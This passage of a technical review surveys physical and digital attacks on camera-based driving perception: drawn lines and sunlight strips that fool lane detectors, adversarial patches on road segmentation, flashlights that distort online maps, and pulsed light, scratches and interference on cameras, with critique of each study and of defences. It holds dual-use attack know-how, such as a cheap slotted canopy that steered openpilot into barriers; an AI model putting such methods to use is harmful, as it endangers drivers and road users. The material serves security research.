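| UltraFast | Row-wise | 25% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| SCNN | Segmentation | 30% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | Curve-fitting | 5% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

A plain line misled LaneATT and UltraFast more effectively than a patch optimised with full knowledge of the network. Sato and Chen suggest that LaneATT is sensitive to straight lines because it builds every lane from straight candidates. UltraFast may rely too much on local features, while SCNN may also use the wider layout of the road, such as the tendency of lane lines to run parallel. These explanations are guesses, because the experiment included only one detector per family.

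PolyLaneNet appears to be the most robust, but the comparison favours it. Its bias towards straight lines is an advantage on highways, which are mostly straight. The low figures in the table also partly reflect a poor attack, because the search missed much better attack lines. When Sato and Chen counted movement to either side as a success, attack lines optimised for PolyLaneNet worked on it in 48% of scenarios, while those optimised for LaneATT worked on it in 90%.

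SCNN strayed too far in 30% of scenarios even with no attack, which casts doubt on the whole set-up. This may be because all four detectors were trained on one dataset and tested on another. At least one published figure must also be wrong, because the black-box patch is reported to move UltraFast in the intended direction in 50% of scenarios but in either direction in only 48%. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but the gap between 30% and 90% is large enough to take seriously.

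In the 2022 version, Sato and Chen note that the Tesla Model S and openpilot use the two families that resisted the drawn line better, and they credit careful design by the companies. The evidence for that is thin, because SCNN is not Tesla's network and still failed against the line in 58% of scenarios. All four detectors are research models, so the table cannot be used to rank the cars on sale today.

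### Sunlight in the shape of lane lines

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) describes an attack that uses sunlight instead of paint or patches. A canopy or panel on private land beside the road casts a shadow across the lane. Two long slots in the canopy or panel let sunlight through, forming two bright strips inside the shadow, which the researchers call negative shadows. The attacker never touches the road and does not need to know which detector the car uses.

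They tested three detectors: CLRerNet, which adjusts straight candidate lines; HybridNets, the multi-task network described earlier; and TwinLiteNet, a lightweight network for lane lines and drivable area. A genetic algorithm varied the length, width, position and angle of a bright strip on the road, repeatedly keeping the best candidates and recombining them. For each candidate strip, the software brightened that area in an overhead view of the road and converted the result to the driver's view. It then measured how much of the strip each detector marked as a lane line.

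All three detectors were vulnerable to strips that were more than 10 m long, about as wide as real markings and nearly parallel to the lane. Strips in a wide range of positions fooled CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet, whereas HybridNets was fooled mainly by strips very close to the centre line or kerb. Narrow strips often did not fool the detectors when the light was weak. Most layouts did not work. Of 2,000 layouts at the highest contrast, 403 (20%) fooled TwinLiteNet, 263 (13%) fooled CLRerNet and 211 (11%) fooled HybridNets.

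The researchers attribute the errors to shadow removal, an image-processing step that brightens shaded areas and may preserve any bright region inside them. To test this, they reduced the contrast of only the strips that had produced a false line. The false line disappeared in 84.4% to 99.3% of cases, compared with 1.5% to 18.1% when they made the same change elsewhere on the road. This shows that contrast matters but, as the researchers partly concede, doesn't establish that shadow removal causes the errors. A bright, narrow strip on dark asphalt looks like paint, and that alone could explain the result.

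#### From simulation to one real car

The team connected openpilot 0.9.5, released in 2023, to the driving simulator CARLA. They tried to make the car miss a left turn, drift into oncoming traffic or leave the road. A single strip was never enough, because openpilot soon returned to the real line or the kerb. Two parallel strips formed a complete false lane, and the car followed it. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of runs in the first two scenarios. Longer strips worked better, and strips 35 m long succeeded in an average of 93.3% of runs across all three scenarios.

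The researchers then built a miniature road 1.65 m long and used a lamp to simulate sunlight. They moved a Comma 3X, a device sold to run openpilot in ordinary cars, along the road. Openpilot made its first error after 10 cm when the strips were lit at 757 lux, and after 64 cm at 40 lux. The experiment confirms that openpilot can detect the strips as lane lines through a real camera. It does not test driving, because a magnet pulled the device along.

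For the full-size test, the researchers fitted a Comma 3X to a 2022 Honda Civic and drove it in a closed area with real sunlight and a slotted canopy. Openpilot mistook first the left strip and then the right strip for lane lines. It steered between them and hit cardboard barriers. The whole set-up cost less than $250.

The painted lane in this test was 1.6 m wide, less than half the width of a normal highway lane and narrower than the Civic, which is about 1.8 m wide. Openpilot may have abandoned it more readily than a normal lane. The study gives no success rate for the real car, so the test shows that the attack can work outdoors but not how reliably.

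The attack depends on the weather and the time of day. The researchers analysed five years of sunlight data from five US cities, looking for periods with strong sun and a shadow at least 25 m long. With the canopy 10 m above the ground, conditions were suitable for 9% to 17% of daylight hours on roads running in typical directions. At 5 m, the range was 2% to 4%.

None of this work involved a carmaker's own lane centring. The Comma 3X result is relevant to users of that device, but the tested software is now about three years old.

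#### Would a driver notice?

Sixty people watched simulated driving videos and pressed a key whenever something seemed abnormal. The researchers told them that the study was about driving in different weather. Overall, 83.6% of participants did not notice the strips, according to the abstract. In the detailed results, the figure was 85% for a wet road and 80% for a clear day.

On the clear day, 14% pressed the key to raise an alarm when there was no attack, and 20% did so when the strips were present. The attack raised the alarm rate by only six percentage points, which supports the claim that the strips look like ordinary sunlight.

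However, the car in the videos moved at only 8 to 10 km/h in the attack scenes, and the viewers were not responsible for driving it. They also had to notice the pattern itself, whereas a real driver could notice the car leaving its lane. The 83.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many drivers would take over in time.

#### Filters and tracking

The researchers tested four simple ways of processing the image before it reaches the detector. They used only frames in which the attack had already worked and counted how often the false line disappeared.

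| Defence | False lines removed |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | close to 0% |
| Median blur | close to 0% |
| Fewer colour levels (4–5 bits per channel) | about 10–18% |
| JPEG compression, usable quality (30 or higher) | typically below 25% |
| JPEG compression, lowest quality | about 39–45% |
| Kalman-filtered lane tracking | 58.5–68.0% |

The filters can destroy a faint pixel pattern, but they do poorly here because a bright strip several metres long survives blurring and noise just as real paint does. The lowest JPEG quality removes more false lines, but it also visibly damages the image and would probably harm normal lane keeping.

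Tracking works better because a strip that suddenly appears beside a well-established lane line is suspicious. But between 32% and 41.5% of the attacks still worked, even though the researchers had designed them against detectors without tracking. An attack designed to defeat tracking might succeed more often, perhaps by using strips that start on the real line and slowly drift away.

### Ordinary roads cause similar errors

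Sunlight through a roadside railing can produce the same kind of bright stripe by accident. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in LanEvil++, a July 2026 set of simulated road scenes that covers 14 everyday sources of confusion, from tyre marks to wet-road glare, at five levels of severity.

Seven lane detectors were trained on 40,000 clean images from the simulator and tested on about 50,000 others. Accuracy is the share of lane points that a detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score is based on whole lines, and a line counts as correct only if more than 85% of its points are correct. The score falls when a detector misses real lines or reports lines that don't exist. The table gives the average drop, in percentage points, across the smaller versions of the seven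 detectors.

| Source of confusion | Examples | Drop in accuracy | Drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic | pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | street lights, fences, railings, wires | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | sun, street lights, vehicles | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Zhang and colleagues call shadows the most disruptive, and they do lower accuracy the most, but reflections lower F1 slightly more. Severity matters more than the type of disturbance. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points at the mildest level and 19.1 points at the most severe. In a small test with a single detector, two sources of confusion together were only slightly worse than one.

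The effects on driving were larger than these averages suggest. Zhang and colleagues ran openpilot five times in each of eight simulated scenes. Road damage lowered the detectors' scores least, yet the tyre-mark scene made the car drive into a wall. This is one reason to measure driving errors separately from perception scores.

They also drove a small robot around a model road, using LaneATT to detect lanes. It completed 32 of 40 runs on the normal road and 9 of 40 when the team added shadows or damaged surfaces. The robot had no proper planner and chose between left, right and straight every half second, so a car could well recover from errors that the robot could not. As with the other studies, the results cover research models and openpilot but no carmaker's current system.

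### Where does an accident end and an attack begin?

The camera image does not show whether a misleading pattern is an attack. A stripe of light from a railing and one from a slotted canopy can be identical, and the detector will make the same mistake with both, even if only one is an attack. In an attack, someone has chosen the pattern, the place or the time because it makes the car fail.

Some cases fall between accident and attack. Some of the repaired roads in LanEvil++ have straight seams that resemble lane markings. A road crew that leaves such a seam has not attacked anyone, but somebody who extends it after discovering that cars swerve there is carrying out an attack, even though the new part may look no different from the old.

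The choice matters for safety assurance because a manufacturer can use many kilometres of recorded driving to estimate how often a misleading railing shadow crosses a lane, but not how likely an attack is. Only 11% to 20% of the tested sunlight layouts fooled each detector, but an attacker can search in simulation for one that works and put it beside a busy road, where it may return on every sunny day.

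Testing with ordinary shadows, cracks and reflections is worthwhile because a detector that fails on them will probably also fail on deliberate copies of them. Passing is weaker evidence of how the detector would handle an attack, because an attacker can look for patterns the test left out.

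## How can an attacker change the area the car treats as drivable?

If a network marks usable road as blocked, the car may brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind, or it may swerve into the next lane. If the network marks a verge, a pavement or the oncoming lane as free, the planned path may cross a kerb, leave the road or meet other traffic.

IoU hardly distinguishes these errors. Suppose the true road is 400 pixels wide in one row of the image. A mask that misses a 20-pixel strip along the kerb has an IoU of 95.0%. A mask that adds 20 pixels of pavement has a slightly higher IoU, 95.2%, even though it could lead the car to put a wheel over the kerb.

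### One patch for many views

A poster that fools a network from only one position is of little use against a moving car. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by optimising a patch for its average effect over many views. The software pastes the patch into a batch of road images, varies its size, position, brightness and noise at random, and adjusts its colours to raise the average loss:

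δ* = argmax over δ of E[L(f(x with t(δ) pasted in), y)].

Here δ is the patch, t is a random transformation and E is the average over images and transformations. The resulting patch is usually weaker in any single view than a patch made for that view, but it works in more views.

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, tested such patches on digital images, in a simulator and on a street. They mainly studied the fast networks ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet. Their attack ignored the pixels under the patch and at first focused on other pixels that the network still labelled correctly.

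The table gives mIoU in per cent. The digital patch covers about 2% of each Cityscapes image. The simulated patch fills a 3.75 by 7.5 m roadside billboard in CARLA. The scene-specific patch uses the exact position of that billboard instead of random placements.

| Test | Network | Random patch | Patch without EOT | Patch with EOT | Scene-specific patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | ICNet | 70 | 54 | 58 | – |
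| Digital | BiSeNet | 63 | 39 | 45 | – |
| Digital | DDRNet | 73 | 55 | 65 | – |
| Simulated | ICNet | 51 | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| Simulated | BiSeNet | 44 | 42 | 36 | 31 |
| Simulated | DDRNet | 51 | 50 | 46 | 46 |

Any patch hides part of the scene, so a random patch is the fair baseline. Patches made without EOT did the most damage in digital images but almost none on the simulated billboard. Even the scene-specific patch reduced performance by at most 13 points there, and by 2 to 13 points at two other billboards.

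For the street test, Nesti and colleagues printed a patch for ICNet as a 1 by 2 m poster. The patch changed the predicted labels around the poster, while a printed random pattern did not. It did not affect distant parts of the image, and its effect weakened as the camera moved away. They showed this in example images but did not measure mIoU, so their results don't show how many points weaker the printed patch was.

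Nesti and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that these results cast doubt on the practical relevance of such attacks. The poster had about one fourteenth the area of the simulated billboard, and the attack targeted the network they had found most robust on Cityscapes. The attack was also designed to cause errors of any kind, whereas an attacker who wants a car to cross a kerb needs only a small error in the right place.

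### A patch made for one network

An attacker who does not know which network a car uses would want a patch that fools several. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues trained one patch for each of seven networks and tested every patch on all seven. They used a simpler version of the loss function from a 2023 follow-up by Rossolini and colleagues, and pasted each 200 by 200 pixel patch at the centre of Cityscapes images.

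Each patch lowered mIoU on the network it was made for. Replacing a random patch with the adversarial one reduced mIoU from 68.4% to 29.9% for BiSeNetV2 and from 81.2% to 44.9% for SegFormer, but only from 65.6% to 62.0% for ICNet. No patch lowered mIoU by more than 0.23 points on any other network, even when both networks were versions of PIDNet (small, medium or large), which share a design.

This is good evidence that a patch made for one network rarely fools another by chance, but weaker evidence that a secret network is safe, because nobody optimised these patches to transfer. Shekhar and colleagues plan to train patches against several networks at once. The experiment also does not show whether the patches would still work when printed or seen from a different viewpoint, because their version of EOT changes only the street image and then pastes in an unaltered patch.

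The patch for the large PIDNet made the network label a broad area in the middle of the road as pavement, which a planner could take for a blockage. In convolutional networks the damage stayed mostly near the patch, while in SegFormer it reached distant parts of the image, as in the localised attacks described earlier. During training of the patch for the large PIDNet, the IoU of the road class recovered slightly while the average over all classes (mIoU) kept falling, so a low mIoU does not prove that the road mask is bad.

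### What road-scene tests leave out

Published attacks on a drivable-area output itself are hard to find. The segmentation section of *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) covers general attacks and calls the robustness of transformer networks an open problem.

Off-road segmentation is similar to drivable-area perception because the network has to tell different kinds of ground apart. Deoli, Vierling and Kumar (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Road Autonomous Driving Segmentation against Adversarial Attacks*, merged two sets of forest and off-road images and attacked two networks with PGD, the multi-step pixel attack. Both networks had an IoU of 69% on clean validation images. On attacked test images, U-Net scored 39% to 48% and LinkNet 58% to 60%. Stronger attacks might lower these scores further, given the near-zero results on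 street images. The study did not pass the masks to a planner.

Drivable-area masks are probably just as fragile under digital attack, but the size and direction of their errors can't be inferred from these tests. Cityscapes labels the oncoming lane and the car's own lane alike as road, so an attack could make the planner treat the oncoming lane as drivable without changing the road score at all.

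*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017) reported digital perturbations that made a network mislabel whole regions of Cityscapes images as another class that suited the attacker. Making a network label pavement as road would be an attack of this kind, but success with digital perturbations is little evidence of what a poster could do.

### Maps drawn while driving

Online map construction is a newer form of the same task. A network takes images from several cameras around the car (six in the studies below) and draws lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as seen from above. An encoder first combines the images into one overhead grid of features. A decoder then produces a fixed number of candidate lines, each with a class, a confidence score and typically 20 points, and the software discards those with low confidence.

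The road boundaries enclose the area where the car may drive. If an attack erases a boundary, the verge or pavement looks free to the planner, and if it adds one, usable road looks blocked.

Researchers score the maps by average precision (AP). A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the real line is below a set limit. AP summarises how reliably the network finds correct lines across confidence thresholds, and it is averaged over several distance limits.

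#### Hiding one side of a fork

In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that these networks tend to draw symmetrical roads. They selected 100 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in which one side of the road diverges while the other stays fairly straight, as at a fork or merge. With no attack, VectorMapNet drew 60 as symmetrical. MapTR, a widely used research network, drew 31 that way according to the results table, or 35 according to the text.

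Only about a quarter of the training frames were asymmetrical. The decoder also lets lines influence each other, so a straight left boundary can cause the right one to be drawn straight when the cameras cannot see the turn clearly. MapTR's uncertainty was lower for these false symmetrical maps (0.178) than when it drew an asymmetrical road (0.464), so a monitor that relied on the network's uncertainty would probably miss the error.

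The attack interferes with the view near the point where the boundary starts to diverge. Lou and colleagues simulated a 3 by 2 m patch and a 3,000-lumen roadside flashlight that blinds the camera in part of the image. One version makes the road appear straight, so a turning disappears and its entrance looks blocked. An early-turn version moves the perceived boundary outwards, so ground beyond the road looks drivable.

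Road straightening reduced MapTR's boundary AP from 48.9% to 39.9% with the flashlight and 39.0% with the patch. The early-turn attack reduced it only to 46.2% and 44.2%, but still clearly affected the planned paths. The table gives the planner results for the 100 asymmetrical frames. In the random search, the attacker tries random roadside positions and keeps the best, using the same number of network queries.

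| Outcome | Attack | No attack | Random search | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal unreachable | Flashlight | 27% | 34% | 44% |
| Goal unreachable | Patch | 27% | 33% | 44% |
| Planned path crosses real road edge | Flashlight | 10% | 22% | 27% |
| Planned path crosses real road edge | Patch | 10% | 11% | 21% |

Lou and colleagues write in their abstract that the attacks increase the rate of unsafe paths by up to 27%, but the rate rose from 10% to 27%, an increase of 17 percentage points. Most of that increase requires no knowledge of the symmetry bias, because the random search with a flashlight already reached 22%. The remaining five points represent five frames out of 100.

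The planner in this test was Hybrid A*, a standard algorithm that searches for a drivable path around obstacles. It used only MapTR's map, with no other source to check it against. The researchers counted planned paths in single frames, and no car or simulator followed them. They chose these frames because the networks do badly on such roads. The 27% therefore applies to planned paths at difficult places and does not estimate the share of cars that would leave an ordinary road.

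#### Transfer and a real test vehicle

The shared bias helps the attack work on other networks, unlike the patches that Shekhar and colleagues tested. When Lou and colleagues used MapTR to prepare the attacks and then applied them to VectorMapNet, the rate of unreachable goals rose by up to 15 points. The rate of unsafe paths did not change significantly, so only the error that blocks usable road transferred well.

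They also attacked VAD, a research network that plans a path from camera images and builds a map as an intermediate step. The attack raised its average path error over the next three seconds from 0.77 m to 3.71 m.

For a physical test, the team drove a vehicle with six cameras through eight asymmetrical scenes on closed industrial roads. The flashlight made MapTR map the road as straight in all eight scenes, and a printed patch of 1 by 1 m did so in seven, though MapTR had mapped one scene as straight without an attack. The early-turn attack worked in three scenes with the flashlight and two with the patch. The results cover one chosen frame per scene, and the vehicle did not steer by the map.

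A square metre of print had more effect here than the larger poster in Pisa, probably because it only had to disturb the view of the turn for the network's bias to cause the error. A blank board might have had much the same effect, since a passing vehicle that hid the turn caused the same error without any attack. Both attacks weaken once the car has passed the device.

*TwinIR* (August 2026) reports that a single-point attack, which hides one boundary, can fail in some places because the network recovers the real shape of the road from another boundary that is still visible. TwinIR's attack also disturbs that second boundary, but only where this improves the result. A visible opposite boundary can therefore help the attacker if its shape suggests the false road, or hinder the attacker if it suggests the real one.

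### Weather and shadows that redraw the map

In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful changes that resemble ordinary shadows, wet patches or road texture. Their system, MIRAGE, uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained on real driving scenes.

MIRAGE converts the camera images into an image generator's compressed code and makes small changes to that code. The generator turns the code back into images, constrained by the real road layout. MIRAGE measures how much MapTR's map has changed, uses the gradient to improve the code, and repeats this process for 30 rounds. A second network can steer the changes towards descriptions such as "a wet road surface". The attacker needs full access to MapTR but none to the planner.

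Wang and colleagues tried to erase real road boundaries in 100 nuScenes scenes and to add false ones in another 100. They compared MIRAGE with a PGD attack that changed pixels by up to about 25 grey levels, and with their own version of Lou and colleagues' patch.

| Goal | Attack | Change in detected boundaries | Off-road rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove boundaries | MIRAGE | −57.7% | 52% | 33% |
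| Remove boundaries | Pixel PGD | −72.0% | 55% | 34% |
| Remove boundaries | Roadside patch | −19.2% | 39% | 20% |
| Add boundaries | MIRAGE | +21% | 15% | 33% |
| Add boundaries | Pixel PGD | −20% | 11% | 25% |
| Add boundaries | Roadside patch | −1% | 3% | 5% |

Only MIRAGE increased the number of boundaries, by 1.88 per scene. In its example, the false boundary lies across the road 6 m ahead. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 m to stop even if it brakes hard, at 8 m/s², so it could not stop before reaching the boundary.

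#### What the planner figures mean

The false-stop rate counts paths that end more than 5 m before the goal and paths that move more than 3.5 m sideways from the original one, which is how removing boundaries can cause "false stops". Most of these may be swerves, because the A* planner in this study penalizes crossing a boundary but does not forbid it, so a path to the goal always exists. Each free cell of its 25 cm grid adds 1 to a path's penalty and each boundary cell adds 200. Crossing a boundary one cell thick therefore adds about as much as driving 50 m of clear road.

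A planner that never crossed a detected boundary would probably stop more often at false boundaries, but it might leave the road less often when the attack erased only some of the real ones.

Wang and colleagues define the off-road rate in two ways. In the main text, a path is off-road if it crosses a boundary that MapTR detected in the unattacked images. In the appendix, it is off-road if any point on it lies outside the true road area. Without an attack, the planner had off-road rates of 24% to 28% on 100 samples chosen because MapTR's maps of them were among its worst. The 52% rate under attack is higher, but it comes from different scenes.

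The roadside patch in the last row is an unintended control for added boundaries. It hardly changed the map and produced 5% false stops, so the 33% for MIRAGE is very likely a real effect of the attack.

Wang and colleagues also report "unsafe" trajectories in 96% of scenes after boundary removal, but they count a trajectory as unsafe if the attack raises the planned path's cost-function value at all. The patch that barely changed the map still scored 87% on this measure. The 96% is not comparable with the 27% from Lou and colleagues, who counted paths that crossed a real road edge.

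When Wang and colleagues gave VAD the images made to stop MapTR detecting boundaries, its path moved by 0.54 m on average. The largest deviation within each path averaged 0.89 m. That is more than the 0.735 m between a centred car and the lane line on a highway, although part of the movement may have been forwards or backwards.

#### From generated images to chalk

Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, classified 80% and 84% of the MIRAGE images as realistic, compared with 97% and 99% of the unaltered ones. No people took part in that test. Images that look realistic may also show an impossible scene, because MIRAGE alters each camera view separately and does not make shadows match between views.

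The team therefore copied the rough shapes of two MIRAGE patterns onto a closed university road in chalk and ran MapTR on new recordings. The pattern for removing boundaries removed the central lane divider from MapTR's map, but MapTR still detected both road boundaries. The pattern for adding boundaries produced a false pedestrian crossing and a fragment of a boundary on the right. The test shows that marks on the ground can change the map in roughly the intended way, but not that chalk can make a planner treat the roadside as drivable or a whole road as blocked. The recordings came from a camera on the roof of a Tesla Model 3, but the test did not involve the car's own driving software.

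## How can the camera itself be disturbed?

The stickers, patches and shadows described so far are part of the scene, and the camera records them correctly. An attacker can also interfere with the recording itself, without changing the road. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 security papers on vehicle cameras in *SoK* and concluded that researchers often overlook the steps between the lens and the neural network. An attacker can interfere with each of those steps in a different way.

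### From the lens to the cable

A scratch, film or sticker on the lens or its cover changes the light before it reaches the sensor. Bright light can also reflect between the glass elements and leave flares in the image. *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (2023) describes an attack that uses such flares, together with the camera's automatic exposure, to create false objects in the image or alter real ones.

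When the scene is bright, automatic exposure shortens the time the sensor collects light. A lamp aimed at the camera can therefore wash out one part of the image and darken the rest. Kühr and colleagues call this kind of blinding uncontrolled because it usually just makes the image unusable.

Many sensors read out their pixels one row at a time, a method called a rolling shutter. If a light changes brightness during the readout, some rows record it as bright and others as dark, which produces stripes across the image.

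Sound can disturb cameras with moving parts. An image stabiliser measures camera shake with motion sensors and compensates for it. Sound can make these sensors register movement that isn't there, and the stabiliser then blurs the image by correcting for it. Sound can also disturb the movable lenses of cameras with adjustable focus. A camera with a fixed lens and no stabiliser should avoid both problems.

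Blur harms lane lines more than the drivable area. If it smears every point sideways over 8 pixels, a line 2 pixels wide spreads over about 9 pixels and keeps only a quarter of its contrast, but the middle of a road 400 pixels wide looks almost the same.

Finally, the image travels to the computer as an electrical signal. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt this signal and leave coloured strips in the picture. An attacker who taps the connection can replace the image data, as researchers did in one study reviewed by Kühr and colleagues. That would give the attacker the access needed for the pixel attacks described earlier.

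### Pulsed light and high dynamic range

A road in sun and shade can vary too much in brightness for a single exposure. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range (HDR). The short exposures keep detail in bright areas and the long ones keep detail in dark areas. The merging software relies on the light staying steady across the exposures.

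Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, violated this assumption with a pulsed lamp. The extra light that exposure b collects is roughly

Q_b = E · t_b,

where E is the strength of the lamp's light at the camera and t_b is the time for which the lamp is on during that exposure. With a steady lamp, the extra light grows in proportion to the length of the exposure, as it does for everything else in the scene. A pulsed lamp can add a lot of light to one exposure and almost none to the next, so the exposures no longer match. The merged image may then be too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker needs a clear view of the camera but no access to its software.

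The team tested seven cameras indoors and compared the pulsed lamp with a steady lamp and with random flashing. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and about a third from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under the steady lamp. Other cameras mostly produced brighter images or lost contrast in parts of the picture.

In a control test on a camera running without HDR, pulsed light reduced brightness by at least half, relative to steady light, in 27% of frames, but by 80% in only 1%. Pulsed light evidently disturbs cameras without HDR too, so HDR merging may explain only the most extreme darkening.

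The attack also has a short range and works best in the dark. In simulation at 4 m, the strongest lamp reduced image brightness by 80% at night but changed it by less than 4% in daylight. The effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m. A car at 100 km/h covers 10 m in 0.36 seconds, or about seven frames at 20 frames per second, so lane tracking might compensate for the affected frames if the lamp stays in one place.

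#### A parked car with openpilot

Domeke and colleagues also placed the lamp 3 m in front of a parked car with a Comma 3X running openpilot. Without the lamp, the screen showed a green path on an empty road and a red, blocked path when an object was ahead. With the pulsed lamp on, it showed neither path.

In the recorded video, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter and were surrounded by glare, and a dark horizontal band hid part of the road.

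The team did not examine what openpilot's network had detected, so the missing path could be a failure or a sensible response to a bad image. The test also did not include a comparison with a steady lamp, so bright light alone might have had the same effect. The result is evidence that a lamp can disrupt the camera image and openpilot's display, but it doesn't show that a moving car would steer wrongly.

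Two years before the pulsed-light study, Kühr and colleagues presented HDR as a way to reduce the effect of blinding attacks. The two findings are compatible, since HDR can help against steady glare while making the camera more vulnerable to changing light. Some newer sensors capture bright and dark detail at the same moment, which reduces or removes the time gap that the pulsed-light attack exploits.

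### Scratches and tape

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines small scratches on a lens or its protective cover. The attacker needs a short time alone with the parked car. The scratch has little effect until light from headlights or a strong reflection passes through it and produces a bright streak in the image.

Scratches on a camera's cover can create streaks that mislead networks that estimate distance from a single image. In tests on nuScenes images, scratches chosen for this purpose made the networks place vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away. Scratched acrylic and glass covers on a real camera also caused large distance errors.

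He and colleagues did not test lane detection. A bright streak across dark asphalt might resemble the strips of sunlight that fooled lane detectors, but it would move with the headlights instead of staying fixed to the road, so tracking would have a better chance of rejecting it.

A group from Munich presented a related idea, the perspective-shift attack, in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors* at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. According to Laskov's *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (2026), the attacker places a special tape over a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Laskov gives no measurements of the effect.

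The name suggests that the tape changes the direction from which light seems to arrive. If so, even a small change could matter, and the image could remain sharp and normally lit. With the earlier example camera (focal length 1,000 pixels, height 1.3 m), a shift of one degree moves the whole image by about 17 pixels. A sideways shift makes a lane line 26 m ahead appear 45 cm from its true position, while a vertical shift makes a point on the road at that distance appear to be 19 m or 40 m away, depending on the direction.

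### Blur and electromagnetic interference while driving

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how corrupted images affect driving in the CARLA simulator. They used two research systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, that turn sensor data directly into driving commands. They blurred the camera images to imitate an acoustic attack on a stabiliser, without using real sound or electromagnetic signals, and left the other sensors untouched.

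The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision, red-light violation or missed stop sign. A perfect score is 100.

| System | Blurred frames | Driving score | Route completed | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100 | 100% | 0.23 m |
| Transfuser | Every frame | 0.13 | 65% | 1.47 m |
| Transfuser | Every 4th | 18 | 100% | 0.13 m |
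| Transfuser | Every 11th | 36 | 100% | 0.22 m |
| Interfuser | None | 74 | 74% | 0.14 m |
| Interfuser | Every frame | 1.5 | 9% | 5.13 m |
| Interfuser | Every 4th | 26 | 75% | 0.10 m |
| Interfuser | Every 11th | 70 | 100% | 0.19 m |

Continuous blur made both systems leave their lane. Occasional blur hardly affected their lane position, so the lower scores came almost entirely from collisions and traffic violations. Two collisions with other vehicles, for example, reduce a perfect score to 36.

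Sahu and colleagues simulated electromagnetic interference by adding coloured strips to camera frames, using a method from *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The results were erratic. At the highest severity, Transfuser completed only 0.3% of the route when every frame was corrupted but scored 100 when every fourth frame was. Interfuser scored 60 with every frame corrupted and 12.6 with every fourth.

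Sahu and colleagues suggest that the strips only sometimes cover something important. Chance is probably also a factor, since every test used the same 1.13 km route, apparently with one run per setting. Interfuser ran out of time in the run without an attack and scored higher in several attacked runs. The large lane departures under continuous blur deserve attention, but the smaller score differences do not.

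### How these attacks compare with marks on the road

A patch on the road can affect every car that passes it, whereas a scratched lens affects one car wherever it goes. The table compares the main types of attack. The entries on visibility and traces are partly inferred from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Access needed | Duration | What people could see | Traces left | What the studies measured |
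|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsed light | Clear view of the camera at short range | While the lamp is on | The lamp | None on the car or road | Brightness, contrast, openpilot's displayed path |
| Sound or electromagnetic interference | A signal strong enough to reach the camera's parts | While the signal is on | Nothing on the road | None on the car or road | Driving score and lane position, in simulation |
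| Scratched lens | Contact with the parked car | Until repair, but active only in bright light | Apparent wear | The scratch | Distance estimates and 3D object detection |
| Tape over the camera | Contact with the car | Until removal | The tape, on inspection | The tape | No figures in Laskov's account |
| Sticker or patch on the road | Access to the road | Until removal or wear | A mark or apparent repair | The material | Lane detection and steering |

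Stored camera images may be the only evidence of an attack with light, sound or electromagnetic interference. This is a good reason to save frames when a car suddenly stops detecting its lane.

Real attacks of this kind appear to be rare. André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity writes in a keynote abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) that confirmed automotive security incidents remain largely limited to theft and chip tuning. However, attempted attacks that leave no trace could go unrecorded.

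None of the experiments on pulsed light, scratches, blur or electromagnetic interference reports how well a network segments lane lines or drivable area under attack. Sahu and colleagues come closest, but they measured the car's position in its lane rather than what the car detected. Lou and colleagues showed that a roadside flashlight could alter mapped road boundaries, and *TwinIR* describes a roadside attack on such maps that is invisible to people. In *Beyond the Glow*, Mitra, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested lane detection directly, but their attack changes glowing lane markers on the road rather than disturbing the camera.

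### What a camera health check can catch

A camera health check tests whether an image is fit to use, without working out where the road goes. It can measure sharpness, brightness and contrast, or compare the image with earlier frames and other cameras. It does not need to identify an attacker, because the car should stop relying on an unusable image whether the cause is a lamp or mud.

Simple checks catch only some problems. Sahu and colleagues tested a sharpness check that caught all the blurred images, but only 12% of those with electromagnetic interference and none of those with a digital attack that makes object detectors detect nonexistent objects. It also flagged about 10% of normal images as attacked, which would mean about two false alarms a second at 20 frames per second.

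Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) reports a similar pattern for lasers, in which basic filters and colour analysis can detect obvious laser marks but subtler ones require checks on the geometry of the scene. A detector that combined both kinds of check was over 90% accurate running on a compact computer.

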